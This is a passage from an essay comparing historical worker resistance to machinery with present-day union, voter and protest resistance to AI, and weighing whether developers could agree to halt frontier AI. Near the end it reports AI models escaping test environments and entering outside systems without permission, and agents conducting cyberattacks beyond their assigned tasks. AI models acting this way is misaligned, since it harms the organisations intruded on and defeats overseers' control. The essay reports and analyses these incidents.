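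Hobsbawm thought these labourers had been the most effective machine-breakers of all, because threshing machines did not return on anything like the old scale. An earlier version of the study, Voth and Caprettini's *Rage Against the Machines* (2017, revised 2019), tested this by comparing parishes where rioters had broken machines with parishes at the average distance from them, 32 kilometres. The more distant parishes adopted 42% more threshing and mowing machines between 1832 and 1853, and had a third more inventors who took out patents in the ten years after the riots.

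The published article omits these results, which are weaker evidence than the main finding. Riot parishes may have differed from the others in ways the statistics did not capture. The figures for machines also come from advertisements, and farmers had good reason not to advertise their threshers after a mob had destroyed a neighbour's.

Collins explains the timing differently. He found that the machines spread faster after 1835, when farms needed more labour, and that from 1850 the migration of labourers to other places mattered more. Many farmers at first threshed only their wheat by machine and kept barley for the flail, so as not to put too many men out of work too quickly. Some employers were still applying the lessons of 1830 in the 1860s. The two accounts are compatible if the riots delayed the machines until there were fewer idle labourers to object. Even a delay of five or ten years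 mattered a good deal to a man who needed winter work in 1831.

### Dockworkers

Dockworkers in the twentieth century were in a stronger position than the Luddites because their unions were legal and goods could not easily bypass the docks. Until the 1950s, gangs of longshoremen loaded most ships a sack or a crate at a time, under union rules that limited the weight of each load and fixed the number of men in a gang. Harry Bridges, who led the union on the American West Coast, concluded that his members could delay mechanisation but not prevent it, and that employers would pay to get rid of the rules.

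Under the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement of 1960, employers gained the right to bring in machines and use smaller work gangs. In return, they promised not to lay off fully registered longshoremen and paid $29 million over five and a half years, mainly for early retirement and guaranteed pay. Casual workers and partially registered men had much weaker protection. Disputes over containers and hiring continued, and they helped cause a 134-day strike in 1971.

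In New York, the union agreed in 1964 to accept gangs of 17 men instead of 20, and employers guaranteed eligible longshoremen 1,600 hours of pay a year. The number of longshoremen in the port fell from more than 30,000 in the 1950s to a few thousand by the end of the century, but employers went on paying many men for whom there was no work. London dockers were less successful. For about two years from 1968, they refused to handle most containers at Tilbury, the city's new container port. Much of the traffic went to Felixstowe, a small port outside the national scheme for dock labour, much as manufacturers had earlier moved away from guild towns. Felixstowe later became Britain's largest container port.

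Workers have since resisted driverless vehicles and remotely operated cranes. In June 2019, thousands of dockworkers marched in Los Angeles against robotic machines, as Frey (2019) describes in *The robot revolution is here. Prepare for workers to revolt*. The terminal operator still introduced the machines, but first agreed to a retraining programme with the union.

In October 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days. It was the union's first coast-wide strike since 1977. President Joe Biden declined to use his legal power to seek a suspension of the strike. The employers offered a pay rise of about 62% over six years, and the two sides put off the question of automation until January. In December, Donald Trump, then president-elect, sided with the union, writing that the savings from automation were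 nowhere near the harm it did to workers. The contract that members approved in February 2025 forbids fully automated equipment until September 2030. Employers may install some semi-automated cranes but must add workers when they do.

This is the clearest recent case of workers keeping a machine out, though they will have to win the ban again in 2030. The ban may have cost employers less than it seems, because automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones, according to a 2021 report by the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body. A union will find it harder to resist a machine that would save employers a lot of money.

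### Why governments changed sides

Carl Benedikt Frey, an economic historian at Oxford, argues that governments' response to machines changed between Elizabeth's reign and the Luddite revolts because rulers' interests changed. For centuries, rulers feared unrest more than they valued extra output, so they usually sided with workers. Later, falling behind other countries became the greater danger. A country that banned a machine would lose trade to one that used it, and the merchants and manufacturers who profited from machines were gaining political influence. According to a summary of Frey's book *The Technology Trap*, the government regarded the mechanised factory as critical to Britain's position in trade. Frey and Rahbari argue that British governments were the first to side with inventors against rioting workers, which might explain why Britain industrialised first.

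The magistrates of Lancashire reasoned the same way after riots against cotton machinery in 1779. They resolved that the machines had caused the riots but had greatly benefited the country, and that destroying them would only move them abroad. The Swing riots are harder for Frey to explain. Import duties protected English wheat from foreign competition, so a threshing machine did little for Britain's trade, yet the government still crushed the riots, presumably to defend property and public order. The landlords and magistrates who wanted the machines put away behaved more like the rulers of earlier centuries, perhaps because they had to live among the people who were burning barns.

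The economists Klaus Desmet and Stephen Parente put more weight on the size of the market. In their model, described in VoxEU's *Unleashing growth*, workers can keep a machine out only if it is profitable enough for employers to want it but not enough to pay for overcoming the workers' resistance. Suppose a machine costs £100 and saves £1 on each roll of cloth, and overcoming resistance costs another £200. A firm that sells 50 rolls does not want the machine. A firm that sells 200 would gain £100, which is too little to cover the fight, so organised workers can win. A firm that sells 500 would gain £400 and can afford to beat them or to get the government on its side.

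In records from 55 Italian cities between the fourteenth and nineteenth centuries, guilds were most common in mid-sized cities, which fits this pattern. However, population is only a rough measure of market size, and big cities differed from small ones in many other ways. Both explanations imply that resistance becomes harder as a machine becomes more valuable and competition more intense.

Frey also notes that modern workers can vote, an advantage over the Luddites, who had no political rights. In a 2017 Pew Research Center survey, 85% of Americans supported limiting machines to dangerous or unhealthy jobs. No American government has adopted such a limit, so workers in general still lack the kind of protection that one union won for its members.

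### Opposition that changed a technology

Opponents who fail to stop a technology can still change how people use it. In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, Juma (2016), a Kenyan scholar of innovation who taught at Harvard, covers nearly 600 years of disputes over innovations such as coffee, the printing press and farm machinery, involving businesses as well as workers. He argues that people often debate a new technology in terms of health, safety or morals when their deeper concern is economic. Opposition grows when they expect a small group to get the benefits and many others to bear the risks. For example, mechanical refrigeration alarmed the ice industry and set off a debate over safety, according to TWAS, an academy of scientists from developing countries. The safety worries had some basis, since early refrigerators used toxic or flammable gases, which engineers eventually replaced with safer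 ones.

Juma's case of recorded music is closer to that of the dockworkers. American musicians were losing work to jukeboxes and to records they had helped make. In August 1942 their union, under James Petrillo, stopped its members from recording. It held out for more than two years against the biggest companies and rejected an appeal from President Franklin Roosevelt. The companies finally agreed to pay a royalty on each record into a union fund that hired musicians to give free concerts, though recorded music went on replacing live players.

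Dairy farmers, who had many votes, got the American government to start taxing margarine in 1886. In 1902 Congress raised the tax on yellow margarine to ten cents a pound, and it did not repeal the tax until 1950. Within a decade of the repeal, Americans were eating more margarine than butter. The farmers had held back a competing product for over sixty years, largely at the expense of poorer customers.

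These cases show that opponents can make partial gains as well as win or lose outright. They cannot show how often opposition succeeds, because Juma mostly studied technologies that eventually became common, and inventions that opponents stopped early would be much less well known.

### What brought delay, compensation or defeat

Much of the difference between the cases came from whether employers could manage without the people who resisted and which side the state took.

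| Who resisted | Could employers get round them? | Whom the state backed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ribbon weavers, 1600s | Yes, by moving to another territory | The weavers, in many places | Local delay, sometimes for decades |
| Luddites, 1811–16 | Yes, with troops to protect them | Employers | Defeat, apart from some brief pay rises |
| Farm labourers, 1830 | Not easily | Employers, though some local officials gave way | Severe punishment, but also delay and some higher wages |
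| West Coast dockworkers, 1960 | Only through a costly strike | Neither side | Compensation |
| Musicians, 1942–44 | Not for long | Employers, but without using force | Compensation |
| East and Gulf Coast dockworkers, 2024–25 | Only at great cost | Largely the union | A ban on full automation until 2030 |

Workers' success depended less on their courage or numbers than on how easily employers could defend their property. Luddites and farm labourers both faced the army, but a mill owner could fortify his mill. One in Yorkshire did so in April 1812, and his guards fatally wounded two attackers. A farmer could not guard all his barns and haystacks, which were spread over open country, so he had reason to give way even after the government had won.

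Workers got compensation when employers needed their consent and the machine promised enough profit to share. Timing also mattered. Bridges sold his members' work rules while ships still needed large gangs, and Petrillo stopped recording while the companies still needed new records. A union at a fully automated port would have few members to call out on strike. The state can also provide compensation. Hans-Joachim Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems let a society adopt productive machines without some people losing too much. The labourers of 1830 had only a failing system of poor relief, and riots were more likely where they had no other work nearby.

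Nearly all of these workers were trying to avoid being replaced, and few tried to stop anyone from building better machines. In these cases, only the local fall in patents after the Swing riots suggests that resistance may have reduced invention. Inventors elsewhere carried on, and farmers later bought their machines.

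## How workers, voters and communities resist AI today

In the autumn of 2026, city workers in Oakland, California, threatened to strike and won protection against losing their jobs to AI. Days later, voters in 40 American localities limited construction of data centres, the warehouses of computers that AI runs on. People are already fighting back, but mostly over how individual employers, schools or towns use AI. Few are trying to stop companies from building more capable systems, and those few have had the least leverage.

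### Union agreements

Hollywood's film and television writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, over pay and staffing as well as AI. Under the contract that ended the strike, text from an AI system doesn't count as a writer's work or as source material. Without this rule, a studio could generate a first draft, hire a writer to fix it and pay her the rate for a rewrite, which is lower than the rate for an original script. Studios must also tell writers when material they provide comes from AI, and they can't require writers to use AI.

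Actors went on strike for 118 days in 2023. Studios now need an actor's consent to make a digital copy of her, and have to pay her for it. They can still use a wholly artificial performer instead of a human, but must first notify the actors' union and give it a chance to bargain.

Both unions had strong leverage because no AI system in 2023 could write or act in a series that many people would watch. But neither got a ban on training AI with its members' work, and both had to bargain again when their contracts ran out in 2026. The unions also could not make studios commission shows. The writers' union counted 42% fewer television writing jobs in the 2023–24 season than in the previous one, largely because studios had cut back on new shows.

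Oakland's city workers bargained over AI three years later, when AI could do much more of their work. On 22 October 2026, members of a union for the city's professional and technical staff voted by 94.1% to authorise a strike. According to Newmoney (2026), they wanted a guarantee that nobody would lose a job or face discipline because of AI, advance notice of new systems, and the right to bargain over them. They called a one-day strike for 5 November, which more than 1,000 workers could have joined (Russell, 2026, *More than 1,000 Oakland city workers could strike Nov. 5*). The city settled before the end of October, agreeing to a three-year deal that requires it to retrain or reassign employees whose jobs are at risk from automation instead of laying them off.

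The strike threat clearly helped. Yassin (2026) points out in *In the Details, Week Ending Wrap Up, 11/1/2026* that the city settled with its civilian unions only after they had authorised strikes. But his account is about pay, pensions and health care. The city, which had reportedly first offered no raises, agreed to 2.5%, 2.5% and 4% over three years. The promise on AI may have been an easy concession by comparison, especially if the city had no plans to lay people off. Members still had to ratify the deal in early November.

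The promise also protects employees but not their positions, so when a retrained clerk retires, the city can leave her old job to a machine. Other recent agreements have similar gaps.

| Workers | What they won | What the employer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | AI text can't reduce a writer's pay or credit | Commission fewer scripts |
| Bus drivers in Columbus, Ohio, 2024 | A veto over driverless vehicles, and a union operator aboard any that run | Use other kinds of automation |
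| City staff in Oakland, 2026 | Retraining or reassignment instead of layoffs | Leave posts empty when people go |
| City staff in San José, 2026 | No hiring, firing, promotion or discipline on AI's judgement alone | Automate tasks to save money |
| Police in Long Beach, until September 2028 | No evaluation or discipline by AI | Adopt AI for other purposes after talks with the union |

The Columbus drivers have the strongest protection against replacement. They won it during a driver shortage, according to Axios' *Self-driving buses?* (2024). Long Beach was short of staff too, with a police vacancy rate of 17%, according to Long Beach Post's *Long Beach police are skeptical of AI evaluating their work*. Employers who can't fill jobs have good reason to avoid annoying the workers they have, although a shortage also makes machines more attractive.

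The clause San José conceded is part of a tentative deal covering more than half of the city's nearly 8,000 employees, according to World Journal's *聖荷西市公務員工會 暫緩罷工危機*. The concession is smaller than it looks because city policy already prohibited fully automated decisions that seriously affect people's rights without meaningful oversight, as the City of San José's *City Counterproposal to IFPTE Proposal #16* (2026) shows. The union still gains protection against later changes, since the city can rewrite its policy alone but needs the union's agreement to change a contract.

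Some unions have asked for a say in how employers introduce AI. In 2025 the healthcare company Kaiser Permanente and an alliance of unions reached an agreement that *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI* (2026) describes as the first comprehensive effort of its kind by a major healthcare employer. Participants in the talks understood the word "inception" differently, which could matter a great deal because staff have little left to decide if a company consults them after it has chosen a system.

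Seth Harris, a former adviser to President Biden, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that this was the critical moment for bargaining over AI. The West Coast dockworkers did well by bargaining early. But only about 10% of American workers, and about 6% of those in private companies, belong to a union. Most office workers whose tasks AI can do have no union to call a strike.

### Laws to protect workers

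Workers without a union can still benefit from legislation. In 2025, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed several AI bills that unions supported. Union leaders tried a more direct threat in February 2026, when Newsom was widely expected to run for president in 2028. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads the state's union federation, said members would have little motivation to campaign for a presidential candidate who ignored the technology taking their jobs, according to CalMatters' *Union leaders have a message for Newsom* (2026).

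On 30 September, Governor Newsom signed several of the unions' bills. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes limits on using AI to fire, overrule or watch workers. One law forbids employers to fire or discipline people based solely on an automated system. Another restricts surveillance, including tools that try to read emotions. Nicolle Pillion, a hospital telephone worker, had described such a tool to CBS News in *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections*. She said it monitored her calls with patients, repeatedly told her that she lacked empathy, and instructed her on how to sound.

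After earlier defeats, the unions won by coming back with a new threat and a governor who needed them. But the word "solely" leaves employers a lot of discretion, because a manager can still dismiss a worker after reading an AI system's recommendation and agreeing with it. The laws also do little for someone whose job disappears. New York went further for state agency staff with a law, in force since December 2025, that protects them from replacement by AI.

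Public employers are adopting AI quickly. Newmoney reports that nearly seven in ten American state and local agencies surveyed by the consultancy Ernst & Young in July and August 2026 had introduced generative AI tools or were doing so. Contracts and labour laws can soften this change and may delay replacement for years in Columbus and the New York agencies, but they do not affect how capable the next model will be.

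### Driverless vehicles

Self-driving vehicles do a driver's whole job, so drivers' unions have mostly tried to keep the vehicles off the road. In California, the Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, backed a bill that would have required a human driver in self-driving trucks. Gonzalez estimated that driverless trucks would eliminate a quarter of a million jobs in the state. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in 2023, saying that existing laws were sufficient (Fortune, 2023). He vetoed a second version in 2024, and a third attempt failed in 2025.

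The best-known target is Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. After one of its cars struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January 2026, the Teamsters called on California to suspend Waymo's licence (Los Angeles Times, *Labor unions urge Gov. Gavin Newsom, California lawmakers*, 2026). That month, San Diego's transit board passed a resolution against the expansion of driverless vehicles. A City of San Diego statement (2026) called the vote "a win for the people". But state agencies license driverless cars in California, so a local board cannot keep Waymo out.

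Opponents did better in New York, where companies need a change in state law to run driverless taxis. In February 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul withdrew a proposal to allow them outside New York City. Public-sector workers in New York and Florida are still trying to block Waymo before it starts. They cite the Columbus agreement as a model, though it binds only the transit agency, not private taxi companies.

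The most serious restriction on Waymo in 2026 came from regulators worried about safety. On 11 November, California barred its driverless cars from freeways after several had driven into a construction closure, and Waymo paused freeway rides across the country. It was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo's analysis of 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. If that is right, safety is a weak reason for banning the cars, and a city that keeps them out to protect drivers' jobs will probably have more injuries. The strongest argument for a ban would then be that it protects drivers' income, which a government could also do by paying them.

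Even a complete ban on driverless cars in New York would only delay the replacement of drivers there. Waymo can keep improving its cars in Phoenix or San Francisco and return under a more welcoming governor.

### School bans

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts restricted students' use of generative AI. New York City banned it through eighth grade, when students are about 14. Los Angeles announced a moratorium for students of all ages, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). Chicago later blocked students' access to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

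These bans came about mainly because parents and teachers worried that pupils would learn less, and only secondarily because anyone feared replacement. A school district can impose a ban fairly easily because it controls its own network and doesn't need other districts to join in. Enforcing the ban is harder. New York's education department listed nearly 40 products that use AI, including the spelling and grammar checker Grammarly and the quiz game Kahoot, according to the education reporter Seminera. Pupils can also use chatbots at home that are blocked at school.

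Google also had leverage over Chicago's school district as its supplier. In November, the company said that schools that ban AI would be unable to use its search engine because AI had become so integral to it. The district said it was looking for ways to suppress the AI summaries and would switch search engines if it couldn't. About 30 people, mostly parents and educators, protested outside Google's Chicago office. The group behind the protest wants a three-year moratorium on AI in schools, and about half of the incoming school board has signed its pledge.

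San Francisco teachers won protections against AI in February 2026 after a strike, but the schools went on buying technology, according to Brown's *SF Educators Win Protections Against AI, but Tech Expansion Continues* (2026). The union for 29,000 California State University staff asked its members in November to authorise a strike. LAist's *Why some CSU faculty are ready for a strike* (2026) reports that one demand was that AI should not replace or evaluate them.

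### Growing use at work

Meanwhile, more people started using AI at work. In the third quarter of 2026, 53% of American employees used it at least a few times a year and 16% used it daily, Gallup found in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026). A year earlier the figures were 45% and 10%. A quarter of American businesses now use AI, according to the Census Bureau.

Most unions are not trying to stop people from using AI, so this growth doesn't mean that resistance has failed. John Samuelsen, the president of the transport union that won the Columbus veto, supports technology that prevents collisions or makes buses more punctual, but he objects to employers who automate without enough thought for safety. A union can get what it wants from such an employer and still see AI take on more of the work every year. But growing use does make it less likely that workers will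 reject AI itself, because someone who relies on it daily has more to lose from a ban than someone who has never tried it.

### Marches, sabotage and violence

People who want to stop frontier AI have mostly protested in the street. On 21 November 2026, about 1,000 people joined a London march organised by Pause AI UK, part of a movement to halt the development of more powerful AI. Their placards included "Stop AI before it stops us" (ETV Bharat, *'One Of The Most Pressing Issues:' Protesters March Against AI In London*, 2026). Two weeks later another group, Pull The Plug, held a "March Against The Machines" to demand tighter regulation and a pause in building data centres. One marcher, a bookkeeper called Jacqueline, complained about lost jobs, farmland, water and the concentration of wealth, which suggests that such marches can bring together many different grievances. In San Francisco,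 a "Stop AI" rally outside a hospital in September drew only a small group.

These numbers are tiny compared with the tens of millions who tell pollsters that they want AI development to slow down or stop. For comparison, police estimated that 750,000 people marched in London in February 2003 against the invasion of Iraq, and Britain joined the invasion a month later. A march puts little pressure on people in power unless they believe that votes or strikes will follow. It can still recruit members and attract reporters, so a small movement may be worth having before an alarming AI incident makes many more people want to join.

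A few people have turned to sabotage or violence. A crowd in San Francisco burned an empty Waymo car in February 2024. Protesters in Los Angeles burned several more in June 2025, but they were demonstrating against immigration raids, so this was not simply resistance to AI. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. That month someone also fired shots at the house of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. The shooter left a note opposing data centres. None of these attacks injured anyone.

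There is no good evidence that anyone has organised a campaign of violence against AI companies, or that sabotage has delayed a frontier model. The main protest groups say they are committed to nonviolence. Violence would probably be ineffective. Data centres have fences, guards and off-site copies of their data, so their owners are more like the mill owners who held off the Luddites than the farmers who had to leave their barns unguarded in 1830. Attacks on people would also make it easier for governments to treat peaceful campaigners as dangerous.

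### Votes against data centres

Opponents of data centres have much more leverage than the marchers, because a company can't build without land, electricity and usually a permit. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures and favoured new limits or requirements in 40 of them, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, a North Dakota town of fewer than a thousand people, which voted against requiring public hearings before large industrial projects are approved. Other trackers' totals differ slightly but show the same pattern.

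*Midterm rout for data centers* (Capital B, 2026) reports that citizens, rather than elected officials, proposed more than half of the measures, and that 77% of voters rejected development. The campaign group Data Center Resistance estimates that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1. That estimate comes from one side of the dispute, but even a much smaller gap would show that money did not decide these votes.

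Most of the measures were milder than an outright ban, though The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) counts at least six places that banned construction. Two of the Ohio cities that voted on bans, Urbana and Hubbard, passed them with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The most common limit, particularly in the Midwest, was a cap on electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, which is roughly what 20,000 American homes use. Some measures last only 180 days. A Kansas measure lasts ten years and only another public vote can lift it, but it applies only to data centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, so a developer could avoid it by installing a cooling system that uses less water.

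Many of these voters were probably not thinking about human obsolescence. Jamil Davis, who organises Black voters in northern Florida, found that people kept bringing up utility bills and data centres on the doorstep. Others objected to noise, water use or the loss of farmland. In Memphis, Black-led groups had earlier fought pollution from a site run by Elon Musk's company xAI. These are good reasons to oppose a data centre, but a company can address some of them and still build it, by paying for its own power supply, using less water or choosing a site further from people's homes.

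A developer can also pay residents directly. A one-gigawatt site costs something like $50 billion, most of it for chips. Paying $1,000 a year to each of 10,000 nearby households would cost $10 million a year, or 0.02% of the price of the site. Desmet and Parente's model of resistance, in which employers buy off or defeat opponents once a machine is valuable enough, would predict offers like this. President Trump has already made AI companies pay an energy dividend to local communities. The dividend did not win over the voters in November, but larger payments might.

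### Whether limits on data centres could slow frontier AI

Of these forms of resistance, only limits on data centres have an obvious way to affect frontier AI. Companies train their most capable models on enormous numbers of chips, and the sites they now want can be 40 times larger than a 25-megawatt cap would allow. People who vote for such a cap to keep their bills down could therefore slow AI without intending to.

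Local bans on data centers have had little effect so far. More than 300 bans in the United States have delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. That is about 6% of the 38 gigawatts the industry expects to bring into operation by 2027. State laws often protect projects that already have approval, so a ban passed this year may not affect what opens next year.

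How much time a given loss would cost depends on how fast capacity is growing. If capacity multiplies by *g* each year and limits remove a fraction *f* of it, the industry reaches any given total later by

delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − *f*)) ÷ ln *g*

If computing capacity doubles every year, losing 6% of it delays growth by about one month, losing a quarter by five months, and losing half by a year. Limits would matter more if they lowered the rate of growth. An industry that doubles its capacity every year grows eightfold in three years, while one that grows by 50% a year takes just over five. These figures are only a rough guide to AI progress, because researchers also find ways to get more from the same chips. A company short of computing power could also protect the training of its next model by offering less to its customers.

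Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that local opponents had blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects between May 2024 and March 2025, and another $98 billion between March and June 2025. Opponents blocked 14 projects completely across the two periods. These totals are probably higher than counts of formal bans alone because they also include lawsuits, refused permits and withdrawn plans. But WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) notes that the number of proposals was growing too. By August 2025, American spending on data-centre construction had already exceeded the total for 2024. A developer who loses in one county can also build in the next, in which case the count includes a blocked project although no computing power has been lost.

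Resistance to AI has not deterred investors. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. After the votes, the J.P. Morgan strategist Stephanie Aliaga wrote that the AI build-out had been on the ballot "and it lost", but she expected longer negotiations, higher costs and further delays, not an end to building. Cameron (2026) reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that she also said efforts to slow construction before the election had either been temporary or struggled to advance. New limits could even benefit companies that already have approved sites by protecting them from competition and letting them charge higher rents.

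AI companies can adapt in several ways. OpenAI and Anthropic are looking for small sites of 20 to 30 megawatts while their gigawatt sites face delays, and some of these small sites would fit under the new caps. Small sites are useful mainly for running existing models, but companies can also train one model across several sites, as Google did in 2023 with the first version of Gemini, its flagship model. Training this way requires careful engineering and very fast connections between the sites, so many small data centres can replace one large one, but not as well.

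Data centre construction can also move elsewhere. A town that fights a data centre near its homes has little interest in whether the next state accepts it. Even if every American state refused, companies could build more abroad. OpenAI and its partners are already developing a one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi. Moving is slow and expensive, though. A new site needs a power supply that may take years to build, and American companies need their government's permission to export the most advanced chips to some countries.

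A statewide moratorium on data centres would do more than dozens of local bans, especially where companies plan to build a lot. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas in November, has called for an immediate moratorium, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Texas has some of the largest AI sites in the world, and a halt there might delay frontier AI by months. She would probably need the legislature's support, and would have to keep that support while neighbouring states competed for the investment Texas turned away.

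## Whether governments and companies can agree to stop

Local votes against data centres cannot by themselves stop AI from surpassing people. Everyone able to build frontier AI would have to agree to hold back or be forced to. This is conceivable, since governments have agreed to give up dangerous but profitable things before, but most of the promises they and the AI companies made in 2026 are not binding.

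### The cultural plateau

In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) use the term "cultural plateau" for an outcome in which humanity bans research that would make AI more capable, so AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. They describe this as one of four ways humanity might survive. In the others, building such AI proves too hard, powerful AI has no goal that requires destroying people, or people can detect and disable any system that does. A ban is attractive because it could work even if nobody learned how to make powerful AI safe.

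The mildest ban Cappelen and colleagues consider would allow existing systems and forbid more powerful ones, but it would be hard to define which systems are permitted. A ban on all machine learning, the method by which computers learn from data, would be easier to define. The most radical version would outlaw programming languages, and with them nearly everything people do with computers. Governments could also control the specialised chips used to train large models, because those chips are scarce and very hard to make. Cappelen and colleagues are looking for a ban that would protect people for thousands of years, so no one powerful can have a reason to break it. A ban that collapsed after thirty years would not meet that standard, but it would give researchers that time to work on safety.

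They see three obstacles to an agreement to stop. The first is that the world does not agree that AI could destroy humanity. They quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who said in 2024 that there was no emergency yet: "We just have a line on a graph that weirdos like me believe in." The second is the temptation to continue, because companies can sell more capable AI and engineers enjoy building it. People also depend on AI more each year, which makes it harder to give up. The third is a collective action problem, because developers are in a race and one that drops out leaves its rivals to carry on.

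The lack of agreement has become a smaller obstacle since 2024, at least among the people who run AI companies. In September 2026 Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for slower progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he had hardened his position because AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and because OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that went beyond their assigned task. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him. But Amodei was not asking for a ban, and he has since called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

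### A game between two developers

A simple game shows how developers may keep racing even if they would all prefer to stop. Two developers, either companies or countries, each choose whether to build a more powerful system. Building one gains the builder 6 units of profit or power, but every system built exposes each developer to 5 units of expected harm, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. The table gives one developer's results in this game and in a second version where the expected harm is 7.

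| Expected harm from each system | Neither builds | Only this developer builds | Only the rival builds | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| 7 | 0 | −1 | −7 | −8 |

Suppose the harm is 5. If the rival stops, the developer gets 1 by building and 0 by stopping. If the rival builds, the developer gets −4 by building and −5 by stopping. Building is better by 1 in either case, so both build and get −4, although each would have got 0 if both had stopped. If the harm is 7, building is worse by 1 whatever the rival does, so both stop without a treaty.

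More generally, if *g* is the gain and *h* the expected harm from each system, a developer does better by building when *g* > *h*, but both would be better off stopping when 2*h* > *g*. With a gain of 6, the developers are trapped when *h* is between 3 and 6. Below 3 they both benefit from building, and above 6 each has reason to stop regardless of what the other does. With ten developers the range is wider, because all ten would be better off if everyone stopped once *h* exceeds 0.6, but none has a reason to stop alone until *h* exceeds 6.

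In this game, the outcome depends on how dangerous developers believe the systems are. If a disaster would mean a loss of 100 for each side, a developer will build if it puts the risk from each system at 5% but stop if it puts the risk at 7%. Nobody can estimate the risk from an unbuilt system that precisely. A general halt also requires every developer to decide to stop. If ten developers judge independently and each has an 80% chance of deciding to stop, there is about an 11% chance that all ten will.

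The game overstates how much belief in the danger matters, because it counts the harm from each system separately. Suppose instead that the first dangerous system does all the damage, so each side loses 7 whether one developer builds or both do. If the rival stops, a developer still does better by stopping (0) than by building (−1). But if the rival builds, stopping gives −7 and building gives −1. Two developers who both thought AI too dangerous might therefore both build, because neither trusted the other to stop.

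In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman write that they increasingly make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. In September, OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which they say put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

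The game also leaves out punishment. When the harm is 5, each developer does only 1 better by building than by stopping, so a government could make both stop by fining each builder 2, without changing anyone's mind about the danger. The game also treats each developer as one person who gets both the gain and the harm, whereas a company's owners keep the profit and share the risk with the whole world. Real developers also have more than two choices, since they can slow down or take more care.

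### Accidents and other routes to a ban

Cappelen and colleagues describe three ways people might overcome these obstacles. The most dignified is reflection, in which governments debate the danger and conclude that nobody should build such systems. Rulers might ban powerful AI simply because it threatened their own position, much as earlier rulers blocked machines because they feared unrest.

AI systems might also persuade people to stop. The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that AI systems may not want to improve themselves, since a system could not be sure that a more capable successor would share its goals. Today's systems help build their successors when people ask them to, so later systems would have to behave differently. People would also have to take advice about AI from AI, which many would have good reason to distrust.

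The remaining route is an accident that serves as a warning. It could convince doubters and help governments coordinate by drawing everyone's attention to the same thing, such as the ability that caused the harm. But a small accident may not move anyone, and a very large one is unlikely or could leave too few people to respond. Suppose a minor accident is 90% likely and has a 2% chance of producing a ban, a serious one is 20% likely with a 30% chance, and a catastrophe is 1% likely with a 90% chance. Multiplying gives 1.8%, 6% and 0.9%, so under these assumptions a ban is most likely to come from a medium-sized accident.

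According to Cappelen and colleagues, the harm must be large, and people must also be able to see that an AI system caused it and believe that a small change to the system would not have prevented it. Otherwise they will blame the operator or ask the company for a repair. A near-accident could be enough if people believed that disaster had been very close. The philosophers add that someone who wanted a ban might fake an accident, though if the hoax were exposed, people would be less likely to believe a real warning.

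They give the airship and nuclear power as possible examples. The fire that destroyed the *Hindenburg* in 1937 ended passenger travel by airship, but aeroplanes were about to take over the Atlantic route anyway. American orders for nuclear reactors were already falling before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. The accident injured nobody, but it made new plants much harder to build. France opened dozens of reactors in the following decade. An accident can therefore stop a technology in one country while another keeps building it, and stopping frontier AI in only some countries would not be enough. Cars kill more than a million people a year, but nobody bans them, probably because the deaths come a few at a time and cars are so useful.

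Several AI companies had accidents in 2026 that meet some of these conditions. Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI have disclosed similar incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. AI systems clearly caused these incidents, but the damage was limited and a company can respond by building a more secure test environment, so they were not the kind of accident Cappelen and colleagues think would lead to a ban. Still, they helped persuade Amodei to call for a slowdown. If Schubert was right about sleepwalk bias, observers may be underestimating how strongly people would react to a worse accident.

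Mass unemployment could also build support for a ban. It would affect people in many countries at once, and unions and political parties already represent many of them. But unions have mostly asked for limits on how employers use AI, and a government could meet their demands by compensating displaced workers while companies kept developing AI.

### Precedents

People have banned valuable or dangerous things before. Cappelen and colleagues mention chemical weapons, human cloning and slavery as possible models, and the ban on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is another. These bans differ in how easily outsiders can detect cheating, whether substitutes were available, and how much people gave up.

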